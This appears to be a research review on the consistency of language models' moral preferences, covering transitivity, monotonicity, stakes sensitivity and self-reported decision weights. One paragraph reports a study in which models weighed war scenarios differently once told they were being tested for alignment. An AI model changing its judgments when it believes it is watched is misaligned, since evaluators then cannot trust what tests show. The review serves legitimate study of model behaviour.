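
### Three tests for choices that vary

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) shows how consistent rankings can look like a cycle when they are combined. In its example, a student offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places at a time. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place. On Monday her ranking is alumni centre, library, coffee shop. On Wednesday it is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Friday it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library. Over the three days, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time.

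A model's answers might therefore vary because it makes errors in applying one ranking, or because it switches between several. Wasson and colleagues test for both possibilities with three models of choice:

- The *weak utility model* requires one ranking such that, in every pair, the language model picks the higher-ranked option at least half the time.
- The *high certainty model* raises this to at least 90% of the time.
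- The *general random utility model* allows many rankings. For each choice, the language model draws one of them at random and follows it without error.

Suppose a language model picks x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% of the time, and x over z 60% of the time. These choices meet the weak test because, under the ranking x, y, z, the model picks the higher-ranked option in every pair more than half the time. They fail the high certainty test because the model picks x over z only 60% of the time.

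They also fail the random utility test. Imagine 100 rankings drawn in the right proportions. Ten of them put y above x, and ten put z above y. That leaves at least 80 that put x above y and y above z, and therefore x above z. The model should pick x over z at least 80% of the time. The general rule is

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

and here the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2. The adviser's choices have the opposite result. They meet this rule exactly (2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1) but fail the weak test.

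A model could pass both the weak and random utility tests by flipping a fair coin for every pair, because every pair would be tied. Only the high certainty test rules this out.

### Five models and seven principles

Wasson and colleagues applied the tests to one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, each of which violates one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. They used people's ratings to sort the descriptions into six blocks, from most to least severe. The most severe block includes a boy setting traps to kill stray cats (physical care), a man stopping his wife from leaving home (liberty), and a US ambassador joking in Great Britain about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty).

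The researchers gave each model two descriptions at a time, and the model answered "1" or "2" to indicate which was morally worse. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and they presented each pair in both orders. Five models, six blocks and two orders gave 60 sets of choices.

The researchers read the probability that the model assigned to "1" and to "2" as the first token (word or symbol) of its reply. This gave them an exact choice probability from a single question, so they did not need to sample answers repeatedly. They had to turn reasoning off for this and leave out models, such as Claude, that don't provide these probabilities. To test for random utility, they checked whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven principles would reproduce all 21 probabilities.

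| Model | Weak utility (of 12 sets) | High certainty (of 12) | Random utility (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

The 36 sets that met the weak test are far more than chance would produce. There are about 2.1 million ways to pick a winner in each of 21 pairs, and only 0.24% of them form a ranking. But only GPT-5.2 often applied its ranking with high certainty.

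Some of the failures on the random utility test may be tiny. The test uses exact probabilities with no allowance for error, so a model with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.92 would fail (0.99 + 0.99 − 0.92 = 1.06) even though it almost always follows one ranking. Llama 4 had only one set with high certainty, and that set failed the test.

### What changes when the options swap places

Reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 cases. That count includes trivial changes, such as GPT-5.2 swapping only its fifth and sixth principles in the most severe block.

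In the same block, Grok's ranking nearly reversed after the swap, with 20 of the 21 pairs changing order. It had first ranked the violation of liberty as the worst and the violation of loyalty as the least bad, and these two traded places. Grok now treated the ambassador's joke as worse than a man confining his wife, and this was its only set to meet the high certainty test.

For those 20 pairs, Grok must have favoured the same position both times, whichever description appeared there. Position effects also appeared in the studies of rewording, but here they can look like a moral ranking. If researchers take every pair from one fixed list of principles and show the earlier principle first, a model that always answers "1" will rank the principles in the order of the list and pass all three tests, whatever the descriptions say.

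Changes in a model's ranking between severity blocks are easier to defend. GPT-5.2 put liberty first in the block with the confined wife, and sanctity first in a block where the sanctity violation involved a corpse. A person could reasonably do the same, because they would be judging specific acts rather than principles in general. These changes still make it hard to assign liberty one weight that applies to every case. Severity also varied within blocks, and people rated the violation of physical care as worse than the violation of loyalty in all six blocks. The rankings therefore can't separate the weight a model gives a principle from the severity of the example, although this doesn't affect the tests of transitivity.

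### How can so few cycles break so many rankings?

*Utility Engineering* put the probability of a cycle below 1% for the largest models, yet 24 of the 60 sets here failed the weak test. Most of this apparent conflict arises because the first figure is per triple and the second is per set. Each set's seven principles form 35 triples, and one cycle is enough for the set to fail. If each triple had an independent 1% chance of being a cycle, about 30% of sets would fail (1 − 0.99³⁵).

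Wasson and colleagues report 39 cycles among the 2,100 triples in all 60 sets, or about 1.9%. Random choices would give 25%. Fifteen of the 24 failing sets contained only one cycle. The models' choices were mostly orderly, but no single ranking could reproduce all of them.

The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how far choices are from a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who ranks shapes numbered 0 to 101 by their number, except for one reversed pair. If the reversed pair is 0 and 2, there is one cycle, which passes through 1. If it is 0 and 101, there are 100 cycles, one through each number in between. In both cases, correcting one answer would restore the ranking.

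A count of majority cycles misses other kinds of inconsistency. The choices with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 contain no majority cycle, but no mixture of rankings could produce them. The count also treats a narrow majority like a large one. A cycle in which the model favours each act over the next 51% of the time may only mean that the three acts are about equally bad, whereas at 90% the model would be contradicting itself regularly.

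### How averaging can create a ranking

Researchers often average a model's choices over many questions before they look for a ranking. The average can be orderly when none of the original choices are. Here are two invented sets of choices among the same three principles:

| | x over y | y over z | x over z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Cycle: x beats y, y beats z, z beats x |
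| Second set | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Cycle in the other direction |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.55 | Ranking: x, y, z |

Neither set fits any ranking or mixture of rankings, but their average passes both the weak and the random utility test. Wasson and colleagues call this an *aggregation artifact*. If every set passes the random utility test, the average does too, because a mixture of mixtures of rankings is still a mixture of rankings. But the average can also pass when the sets fail. On the weak test, averaging can turn failures into a pass or passes into a failure, since two sets that each follow a ranking can average to a cycle.

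When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both tests. All four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad, much as most people do. Gemini's averaged set passed the random utility test, although none of its 12 separate sets did. Llama 4, the fifth model, still had 11 cycles.

For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the model's average ranking matches none of its separate rankings. Wasson and colleagues say the same of GPT-5.2, but their detailed results show that it gave exactly its average ranking in the fourth severity block, in both orders.

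Averaging the two orders is still useful for offsetting a bias towards options in one position. Averaging across severity blocks is harder to justify because it combines judgments about different acts. Wasson and colleagues did both at once, so their results don't show which one produced the orderly rankings. Someone who asks a model a single question presents the options in only one order, so the answer may not follow the average ranking.

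### Are people more orderly?

The design came from *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, which gave similar tests to 28 people. All 28 made choices consistent with both the weak utility model and the random utility model. A version that allowed only a low error rate fit their choices poorly, so people's moral choices also vary a good deal.

This comparison favours people. Researchers have to estimate a person's choice probabilities from a limited number of answers, so their tests allow for sampling error, while the models' exact probabilities got no such allowance. Still, other data also suggest that people are consistent. Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined more than 20 studies of people and animals, some designed to provoke cycles, and found violations of the random utility rule about as often as expected by chance. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive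 preferences* found that people with damage to one part of the brain made unusually variable choices, but not cyclic ones.

Models' choices also form cycles outside moral questions. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, used first-token probabilities to study how 20 models chose between gambles for money. Many of the models violated transitivity substantially and systematically. The gambles were a hard test because they came from experiments that had produced cycles in people's choices.

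### Moral answers on a budget

Economists can also test whether choices fit a ranking by changing the price of each option. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, adapted this method to moral questions and found more consistency than Wasson and colleagues did, at least in some models.

Each of 39 models rated its agreement with five statements from 0 to 5. One was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, and another was that it is acceptable to use personal data without consent for the benefit of society. Then, in each of 160 rounds, the model picked one of up to 100 ready-made sets of five answers. All the sets in a round met the same constraint. For example, twice the first answer plus the other four might have to equal 12, so each extra point of agreement with the first statement meant two fewer points across the other four. Other rounds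 gave more weight to a different statement, or applied the constraint to disagreement instead of agreement.

If a model picks one set of answers when the budget also allowed another, it should not later pick the second when the first would have used less of the budget. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* extends this rule to chains of choices. Choices satisfy the axiom exactly when some utility function could explain them.

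None of the 39 models made choices that fully fit a single ranking. Seror compared each model's consistency with that of 1,000 simulated runs that picked at random from the same options. Seven models were more consistent than at least 95% of the random runs, and two of these beat 99%. Only about two models in 39 should reach the 95% mark by luck, so some of the seven probably have approximately stable preferences. For the other 32, the test could not rule out random choice at that level.

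Seror also estimated the seven models' ideal answers, which were all fairly close to the neutral midpoint of 2.5. That is weak evidence of a moderate moral outlook, because random picks would average near the midpoint too. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, answered 0 to every question when it was free to choose, but its estimated ideals ranged from 2.2 to 2.8. The free answers may have been self-censored, as Seror suggests, or the estimates may mostly reflect noise.

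The test may also have been too hard, because the 100 options were a random selection and sometimes left out the answer a consistent model would have chosen. Seror collected the data in October 2024, and later models may do better.

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, gave 1,745 people a similar test, asking how many civilians a country should sacrifice to save soldiers and end a war. Across 21 scenarios, the number of soldiers saved for each civilian sacrificed varied from 1.17 to 7. Between 71% and 78% of participants never violated the axiom, depending on whether the civilians or the soldiers had willingly supported the war. Random answers produced a median of 61 violations. Most participants chose a compromise at least some of the time, so their consistency did not come just from always sparing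 the civilians or always saving the most lives.

These people were much more consistent than Seror's models, but they had an easier task. They weighed two quantities against each other and chose from at most seven options, while the models compared sets of five answers. Giving models the same war scenarios would allow a fairer comparison.

### One ranking or several?

A model whose choices don't fit one ranking might, like the adviser, have several consistent rankings that it uses at different times. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this idea on seven open-weight models. For each pair drawn from 50 people whom a runaway car might hit, the models chose which person to sacrifice. They also compared jokes, US city populations and isotope half-lives.

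Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one ranking plus random noise could explain the choices. If the noise is the same for every item, the model should be most decisive about items that are furthest apart in the ranking. So if it usually picks x over y and y over z, it should pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Nearly every combination of model and task broke this rule by more than chance would explain, even when the wording and the order of the options were fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

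The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* is more flexible because it lets the utility of some outcomes vary more than that of others. It could fit some of the milder violations, but it cannot produce a majority cycle like this one.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model with up to five rankings. For each comparison, it draws one of the rankings and usually chooses the item with the higher score in that ranking, though it sometimes chooses at random. They tested its predictions on pairs they had left out of the fitting. Using several rankings generally predicted these choices at least as well as using a single ranking, and the gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

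On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Human answers to the same dilemmas gave 2.6. The main human ranking accounted for 59% of comparisons and favored children and pregnant women. A second accounted for 26% and favored doctors and executives instead. If a model switched evenly between two rankings like these, a single utility function fitted to its answers would place children and doctors close together, even though each answer favored one over the other.

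Chawla and colleagues tested whether a mixture of rankings predicts choices better than one ranking does. A mixture can do this without reproducing the choices exactly, so their results need not conflict with those of Wasson and colleagues, who found that only 13 of 60 sets fitted any mixture. Chawla and colleagues also pooled answers from four wordings and both orders, which makes a mixture easier to fit. Some of the rankings they found may therefore reflect a particular wording or position rather than a distinct moral outlook.

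The factual tasks give another reason for caution. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues attribute such results to confusion about particular facts, but they interpret several rankings on the moral dilemmas as a sign of plural values, even though the statistical pattern is the same. They acknowledge that they would need independent evidence, such as the model's written reasoning or internal activity, to show what the rankings represent.

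### Would reasoning help?

Wasson and colleagues, who tested models that answered immediately, note that models sometimes reach different conclusions when they can elaborate first. Reasoning may well make choices more consistent. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of the axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, but substantially fewer when models used additional reasoning tokens.

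However, training a model to reason does not guarantee a single ranking. DeepSeek-R1 14B was trained to reason, but its moral choices needed more rankings than those of any other model that Chawla and colleagues tested. A larger reasoning model might need fewer. To test the effect of reasoning directly, researchers could give the same model the same 21 pairs with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, they would have to ask each question many times, because the probability of the first token no longer gives the probability of the final choice.

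## Do the choices respond to how much is at stake?

An exchange rate implies that a choice flips exactly once as the stakes on one side grow. If a model treats one death as being as bad as 500 broken legs, it should prevent the death rather than 400 broken legs, but prevent the broken legs once there are 600. If it went back to preventing the death when there were 700, no exchange rate could describe its choices. This would violate monotonicity, because making an option better would have made the model less likely to choose it.

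Tests of transitivity can miss this problem because they usually compare a fixed list of outcomes. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests for it by making the outcomes better or worse in small steps.

### Seven versions of one outcome

The researchers took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and chose one property of each that makes it better or worse, such as the depth of a recession. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote three worse and three better versions of each outcome, making a seven-step *ladder* with the original in the middle. In an invented example, a ladder about a malaria vaccine could run from one that slightly eases symptoms to one that prevents the disease entirely.

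Another model, GPT-5.5, checked the ladders. The researchers kept a ladder only if GPT-5.5 chose the higher step in at least 95% of direct comparisons and put all seven steps in the intended order from a shuffled list. They also dropped ladders when GPT-5.5 repeatedly found that most steps changed something besides the chosen property. Of the 146 ladders, 100 remained.

The study covered 16 model configurations, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two. When the models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they picked the higher one 97.3% of the time on average.

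The models also compared each step with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times per pair, ten in each order. The win rates at the seven steps form a curve, and each configuration produced 3,000 curves. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. For example, a curve of 0.10, 0.25, 0.35, 0.50, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 passes but would fail if the fifth value were 0.45.

On average, only 59.5% of curves passed, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%. This is far better than chance, because only one of the 5,040 ways to order seven different win rates never falls. If dips were independent and equally likely at each of the six steps up a ladder, a dip at about one step in twelve would be enough to produce the 59.5% pass rate.

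Ajayi and colleagues argue that these failures show that the models' own preferences conflict, since the same models nearly always recognise the better version. Suppose a model prefers a fully effective vaccine to a partly effective one, and the partly effective one to a new school, but prefers the school to the fully effective vaccine. Its preferences then form a cycle. However, a dip creates a cycle only if the win rate falls from above one half to below it. A dip from 0.95 to 0.90 also fails the test, though the model still usually picks the same option.

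### A coherent model can fail, and an insensitive one can pass

Chance can also produce dips. If a model's true choice probabilities at the seven steps were exactly the values in the passing example, and its 20 answers at each step were independent, its results would still contain at least one dip more than half the time.

The models' real answers were less random than that. The researchers set the temperature to zero and report that win rates tended to be near 0 or 1. But one stray answer in 20 can still turn a pass into a failure. Their appendix describes a resampling check to distinguish chance dips from real ones, but the tables don't include its results. The true rate of reversals is therefore probably lower than 40.5%, though we can't say by how much.

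The lowest score is particularly hard to interpret. It belongs to GLM-4.5 Base, a model that hasn't been trained to act as an assistant. Ajayi and colleagues say it shows a strong trend in the wrong direction, but their test for a rising trend was significant for 87.4% of its curves. Leaving this model out raises the average to 62.8%.

A model that doesn't respond to the stakes can also pass, because a flat curve never falls. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but its average curve was notably flat. The researchers used the Jonckheere–Terpstra test to check whether individual answers trended upward across ordered steps. Only 58.0% of this configuration's curves had a significant upward trend, the lowest share in the study. At least 22% of its curves therefore passed without one.

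Some of those flat curves may be reasonable. If the outside statement described the end of all wars, a coherent model could choose it over every version of the malaria vaccine. Opus 4.6 also picked the higher step in 98.2% of direct comparisons, so it distinguished between the steps. A flat curve would be more informative if the outside statements were closer in value to the ladders.

A study about money has a clearer case of insensitivity. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, asked six models whether a household should vote for cleaner rivers at a yearly tax of between $20 and $3,000. For a household earning $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 trials of the first round, whatever the tax. But when asked for the most that a household earning $100,000 should pay, it gave median answers of $575 to $1,650. So it voted for taxes well above the maximum it gave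 for a richer household. A bias towards "yes" could explain this, since the researchers did not swap the order of the two answers.

Ajayi and colleagues ran other tests to see whether the models respond to the steps at all. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test found a significant rise in 77.2% of all curves. This figure may be somewhat high, because the test treats 20 nearly identical answers as separate evidence. The researchers also measured how closely each curve fits the nearest one that only rises or only falls. The average R² was 0.932 (1 would be perfect), so most dips were probably small. But this measure doesn't distinguish rising curves from falling ones.

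The best evidence comes from a test in which the researchers fitted a formula to 80% of the pairings between steps and outside statements, then used it to predict the model's choices in the other 20%. The formula used the step number and the identity of the statement. Its predictions averaged 91.8% on a measure where guessing scores 50% and perfectly separating wins from losses scores 100%, compared with 66.4% after the researchers shuffled the step numbers. Knowing how good a version is therefore helps a lot in predicting a model's choices, even though a particular improvement may not help that option win.

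### Does reasoning help more than size?

For six models, the researchers compared results with reasoning off and on:

| Model | Curves that never fell: off | On | Curves with a significant rise: off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
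| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the pass rate for five of the six models, and by a lot for the GPT-5.4 family. But for all six, it lowered the share of curves with a significant rise. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models giving the same answer at every step, which flattens the curve. The accuracy of held-out predictions did rise for every model, from 85.4% to 94.3% in the case of GPT-5.4 Nano. Reasoning seems to make choices more regular, but it's less clear that it makes them more responsive to the stakes.

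Size had no consistent effect on the pass rate. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 in both modes, and Ministral 3B, a very small model, passed about as often without reasoning (58.2%) as GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. This counts against the claim in *Utility Engineering* that coherence grows with scale. Larger models were better at recognising an improvement when they compared the steps directly. Without reasoning, accuracy rose from 95.8% for GPT-5.4 Nano to 98.4% for Mini and 99.0% for the full model, and Ministral 3B had the lowest accuracy, 90.8%. But larger models didn't apply that judgment more consistently when they compared the outcome with something else.

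Ajayi and colleagues suggest that small models may become more coherent when developers train them on the outputs of larger ones. They did not test this.

Larger models seem to make moral choices closer to people's. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 model configurations with people on dilemmas about self-driving cars. A tenfold increase in size reduced the distance from average human preferences by about 21%, and reasoning helped smaller models more. But a model could match people's average preferences and still reverse its choice when one option improves.

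Newer models may also be more consistent. The river study tested whether models value a policy for a whole region at least as much as the same policy for the local area inside it, as they should. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the whole region less in five of eight comparisons, and in at least one of those the gap was larger than chance would explain. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every comparison that Alexander and Kling could score.

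The ladder results varied by subject too. On ladders about life and species, 68% of curves passed without reasoning and 89% with it, compared with 38% and 39% on ladders about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models are less coherent on subjects where their training text contains real disagreement. But only four ladders were about life and species, and only three were about personal freedom. Another 29 were about US politics and 15 about personal finances, so the overall pass rate mostly describes choices that aren't matters of life and death.

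### Do judgments of parts add up?

Each ladder changes one property at a time, but most moral decisions involve several considerations. A weighted sum assumes that each consideration counts the same in combination as alone. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* tested a similar assumption by asking ten models which of two people was morally better, given what each had done.

The models first compared people described by a single act, drawn from a list of 229. The researchers converted the answers into Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each act started at 1,000 points and gained points for a win, with more for beating a higher-rated act. The models then compared 160 people described by two acts each, and the researchers rated these people the same way. In total, the models made 29,134 choices.

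If moral judgment is additive, a profile's rating should follow from the sum of its two acts' ratings. The sums explained 73% of the variation in profile ratings on average, but this is weaker evidence for adding than it seems, because any rule that takes both acts into account would predict the ratings fairly well. The profile ratings were also closer together than the sums: when two sums differed by 100 points, the profile ratings differed by about 86, or 89 after correcting for errors in the rating method.

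A sharper test compares profiles with nearly equal sums. Some profiles paired an extreme virtue with a minor wrong, such as pulling a stranger and a baby from a burning car but having drinks with a colleague during work hours. Others paired two minor virtues, such as enforcing a rule and reminding a waiter about an unpaid bill. The two groups' sums averaged 2,119 and 2,120, but the profiles with an extreme virtue rated 35 points higher. All ten models favoured them, though the effect is small, since a 35-point lead under the Elo formula means winning about 55% of the time.

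The ratings themselves may cause some of this effect. Each act took part in only about 15 comparisons, so an outstanding act's rating could not rise far above 1,000 and may understate how strongly the model favors it. Removing acts that had won or lost every comparison increased the difference to 42.6 points, which counts against this explanation, but acts that lost only once or twice could still be underrated.

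The researchers gave ten of the comparisons to 25 people. In five of them, one profile had a much higher sum, and people agreed with the models' average preference in 91.2% of their choices. The other five set an extreme virtue and a minor wrong against two minor virtues. All ten models favoured the same profile in each of these, but people agreed with them in only 62.4% of their choices, which is not reliably different from an even split.

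Because every profile had exactly two acts, the study can't distinguish adding from averaging. The difference matters for monotonicity. A judge who averages would think less of someone who rescued a baby and returned a lost wallet than of someone who only rescued a baby, because the smaller good deed lowers the average. The study cites research in which averaging described people's evaluations of character well. Testing whether models average would require comparing the same person with and without the extra good deed.

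### Numbers of lives

The ladder study left out outcomes that differ only in amount, so its results don't show how models respond to the number of people affected. Models do generally prefer to save more people. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) found that many models were more than 50 percentage points more likely to spare a group when it was the larger one. But that result reflects only which group was larger, and an exchange rate depends on how much larger it was.

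Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, varied the numbers more finely. In the text-only part of their experiment, six models said yes or no to sacrificing some people to save others in nine dilemmas. The ratio of people saved to people sacrificed took seven values from 1:10 to 10:1. Most models said yes more often as the ratio rose. Llama 3.2 90B, for example, said yes about 10% of the time at 1:10 and about 60% at 10:1.

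LLaVA-v1.6-34B acted about 10% of the time whatever the ratio of lives saved to lives lost. It may have ignored the numbers, but it would also give a flat curve if it treated killing as always wrong or had a strong bias towards "no", which earlier studies found in several models. Researchers could distinguish these explanations with dilemmas in which both options save people and neither requires killing anyone. Yang and colleagues also treated sacrificing one person to save two as equivalent to sacrificing two to save four, so their curves measure sensitivity to the ratio but not to the total number of lives.

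Sensitivity to the stakes can also depend on whether a model is told that it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had 20 models rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. At first, the probability of success had the largest effect on 17 models. After Chupilkin added one sentence saying that the models were being tested for alignment with human values, the number of civilian victims had the largest effect on 12. This was mainly because success and domestic support had less effect, while the effect of civilian victims did not clearly increase. The scenarios described the number of victims only as "low" or "high", so the study doesn't measure how the ratings would change between 100 deaths and 10,000.

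Ratings can rise much more slowly than the stakes. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various sums of money. In nine models, the ratings grew in proportion to the amount raised to a power between 0.01 and 0.37. At 0.37, an amount ten times as large gets a rating about 2.3 times as high, and at 0.01 the rating hardly changes.

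If ratings of injuries behaved the same way, an exchange rate calculated from them could be badly wrong. Suppose a model rates the badness of one broken leg at 10 and of one death at 100. Dividing the ratings gives a rate of ten broken legs to one death. But with a power of 0.37, it would take about 500 broken legs to reach a rating of 100.

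## Can a model report the weights behind its own choices?

When a model gives honesty a weight of 0.50 in a decision, that weight is accurate only if honesty has about that much effect on what the model chooses. Researchers check this by estimating a second set of weights from the choices themselves and comparing the two sets. The main comparisons of this kind use apartments, medicines and software, because it is easier to measure how much two apartments differ in size than how much two acts differ in honesty.

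### Recovering weights from choices

Suppose a model repeatedly chooses between pairs of apartments that differ in size and noise. Because the differences vary from pair to pair, researchers can learn much more about how the model weighs size and noise from many choices than from one. If the model accepts much more noise for slightly more space, it must give space more weight.

*Logistic regression* turns this reasoning into a calculation. It assumes that

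ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

where p is the probability of choosing apartment A. Each d is the difference between A and B on one attribute, as a share of that attribute's range, and each w is the attribute's weight. Suppose sizes run from 500 to 1,500 square feet and noise from 30 to 70 decibels. Apartment A is 200 square feet larger than B (a difference of 0.2) but 20 decibels louder (0.5). With a weight of 4 for size and −2 for noise, the right-hand side is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, so the model should pick A about 45% of the time. In practice, researchers know the choices but not the weights, so a program searches for the weights that make the observed choices most likely.

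Doubling every weight would make the model more decisive without changing which apartment it prefers, so only the relative sizes of the weights matter. Each difference is measured as a share of the range, so these are swing weights, which measure how much a change across the full range affects the choice. They need not match the model's general ratings of importance.

### Reporting weights that came from training

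A model that prefers quiet apartments and says so may simply know that most people like quiet. *Self-Interpretability* ruled out this explanation by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that nobody could guess. The researchers invented 100 shoppers, such as Macbeth looking for a condo and Jason Bourne looking for a central vacuum system. They gave each shopper five random weights between −100 and 100 for attributes such as ceiling height, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then trained the models on 50 example choices per shopper without showing them the weights.

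After this training, each model made 50 new choices for every shopper. The weights fitted to these choices correlated with the random weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so the models had learned the preferences well. Each model then reported how heavily it weighted each attribute, in separate conversations where it could not see its earlier choices. The table shows how closely these reports matched the fitted weights.

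| Correlation between reported and fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights: reports from the original, untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random weights: after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random weights: after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights the model already had: before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Weights the model already had: after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

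The figures for the untrained models were near zero, so common sense could not have produced the later reports. For the further training, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half the shoppers and tested them on the other half.

The bottom two rows concern 100 new shoppers, for whom the models had to rely on their existing preferences. Training on reports helped here too, which suggests the models learned something more general than a list of answers. However, common sense could have contributed to these two correlations, because it can shape both a choice and a report. After training, the models were a little less accurate than people reporting on their choices of rental homes.

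These correlations depend on whether a model reports the right direction for each preference, as well as the right strength. Suppose a model reported +100 for every attribute its shopper wanted more of and −100 for every attribute the shopper wanted less of. These reports would contain no information about strength, but their correlation with weights spread evenly between −100 and 100 would still be about 0.87. If the same kind of report had the right direction for only 81% of attributes, the correlation would be 0.54, and at 93% it would be 0.74.

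The models may have known more about strength than this, but the correlations alone don't show it. The direction of a moral weight is usually obvious, since we expect a model to count honesty in an act's favour. The useful part of "honesty 0.50" is therefore the strength, and *Self-Interpretability* provides weaker evidence about strength than about direction.

### Introspection or stored knowledge?

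The researchers did not test whether the models were introspecting. Training on Macbeth's choices may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's preferences correctly without examining how they choose. A person can know that they are a vegetarian without watching themselves turn down a steak.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) credit the study with strong controls but repeat the caveat that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge rather than monitoring of a decision as it happens. Their high standard for introspection requires that a report depend on internal states that nobody could infer from the input, and that the model represent those states as its own. In experiments on two other kinds of introspection test, they found simpler explanations for the models' success.

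A report drawn from stored knowledge could still predict the model's choices, because the report and the choices would share a cause.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* looked for such a shared cause in the open Qwen3 models, again using random preferences about products. Accurate reporting appeared much later in training than accurate choosing. Early in the 32-billion-parameter model's training, its fitted weights correlated at 0.82 with the random ones, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its fitted weights. Later, the two figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained it on reports. The smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports did not become accurate, and those of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

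The researchers then built 32 pairs of models with the same preferences. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported its weights accurately. For each model, the researchers measured how much each newly trained component contributed to choosing and, separately, to reporting. They compared the two sets of contributions on a scale where 1 means the same components matter in the same proportions. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. Switching on only the components that mattered most for one task restored much more of the other task in the accurate reporters than in the others.

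This is good evidence that accurate reports and choices can draw on the same stored preferences. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so we can't yet use the method to verify a single model's report. A model with a low score might have learned to give correct reports through a separate mechanism.

### Naming the attribute that decided a choice

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software and to name the attribute that mattered most. Each option had four attributes, such as efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, each at a low, medium or high level. The study tested Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B with and without reasoning, and GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano with low and minimal reasoning.

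For each model and theme, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to answers on 400 problems and tested it on 100 others. An attribute's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the options on that attribute. The *driver* is the attribute that contributes most to the option the regression predicts.

The driver is not always the attribute with the largest weight. Suppose the weights for the four drug attributes are 1.2 for efficacy, 1.0 for safety, 0.5 for adherence and 0.4 for durability. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and adherence, drug B is two levels better on safety, and they are equally durable. Efficacy and adherence contribute 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7 for A, and safety contributes 2 × 1.0 = 2.0 for B, so the regression predicts B and the driver is safety. A model that always names the attribute with the largest weight would wrongly answer efficacy.

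The regression predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on the test problems, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted all four attributes equally. But the attribute a model named matched the driver only 61.0% of the time. The rate ranged from 36.8%, for GPT-5-nano choosing software without reasoning, to 85.2%, for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with reasoning. Reasoning raised the rate in every theme for three of the four models. It lowered the rate for Ministral, whose choices also became harder to predict.

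When the researchers replaced durability with the thickness of the border on the drug's label, models named the border in only about 0.2% of cases, so they were not naming attributes at random.

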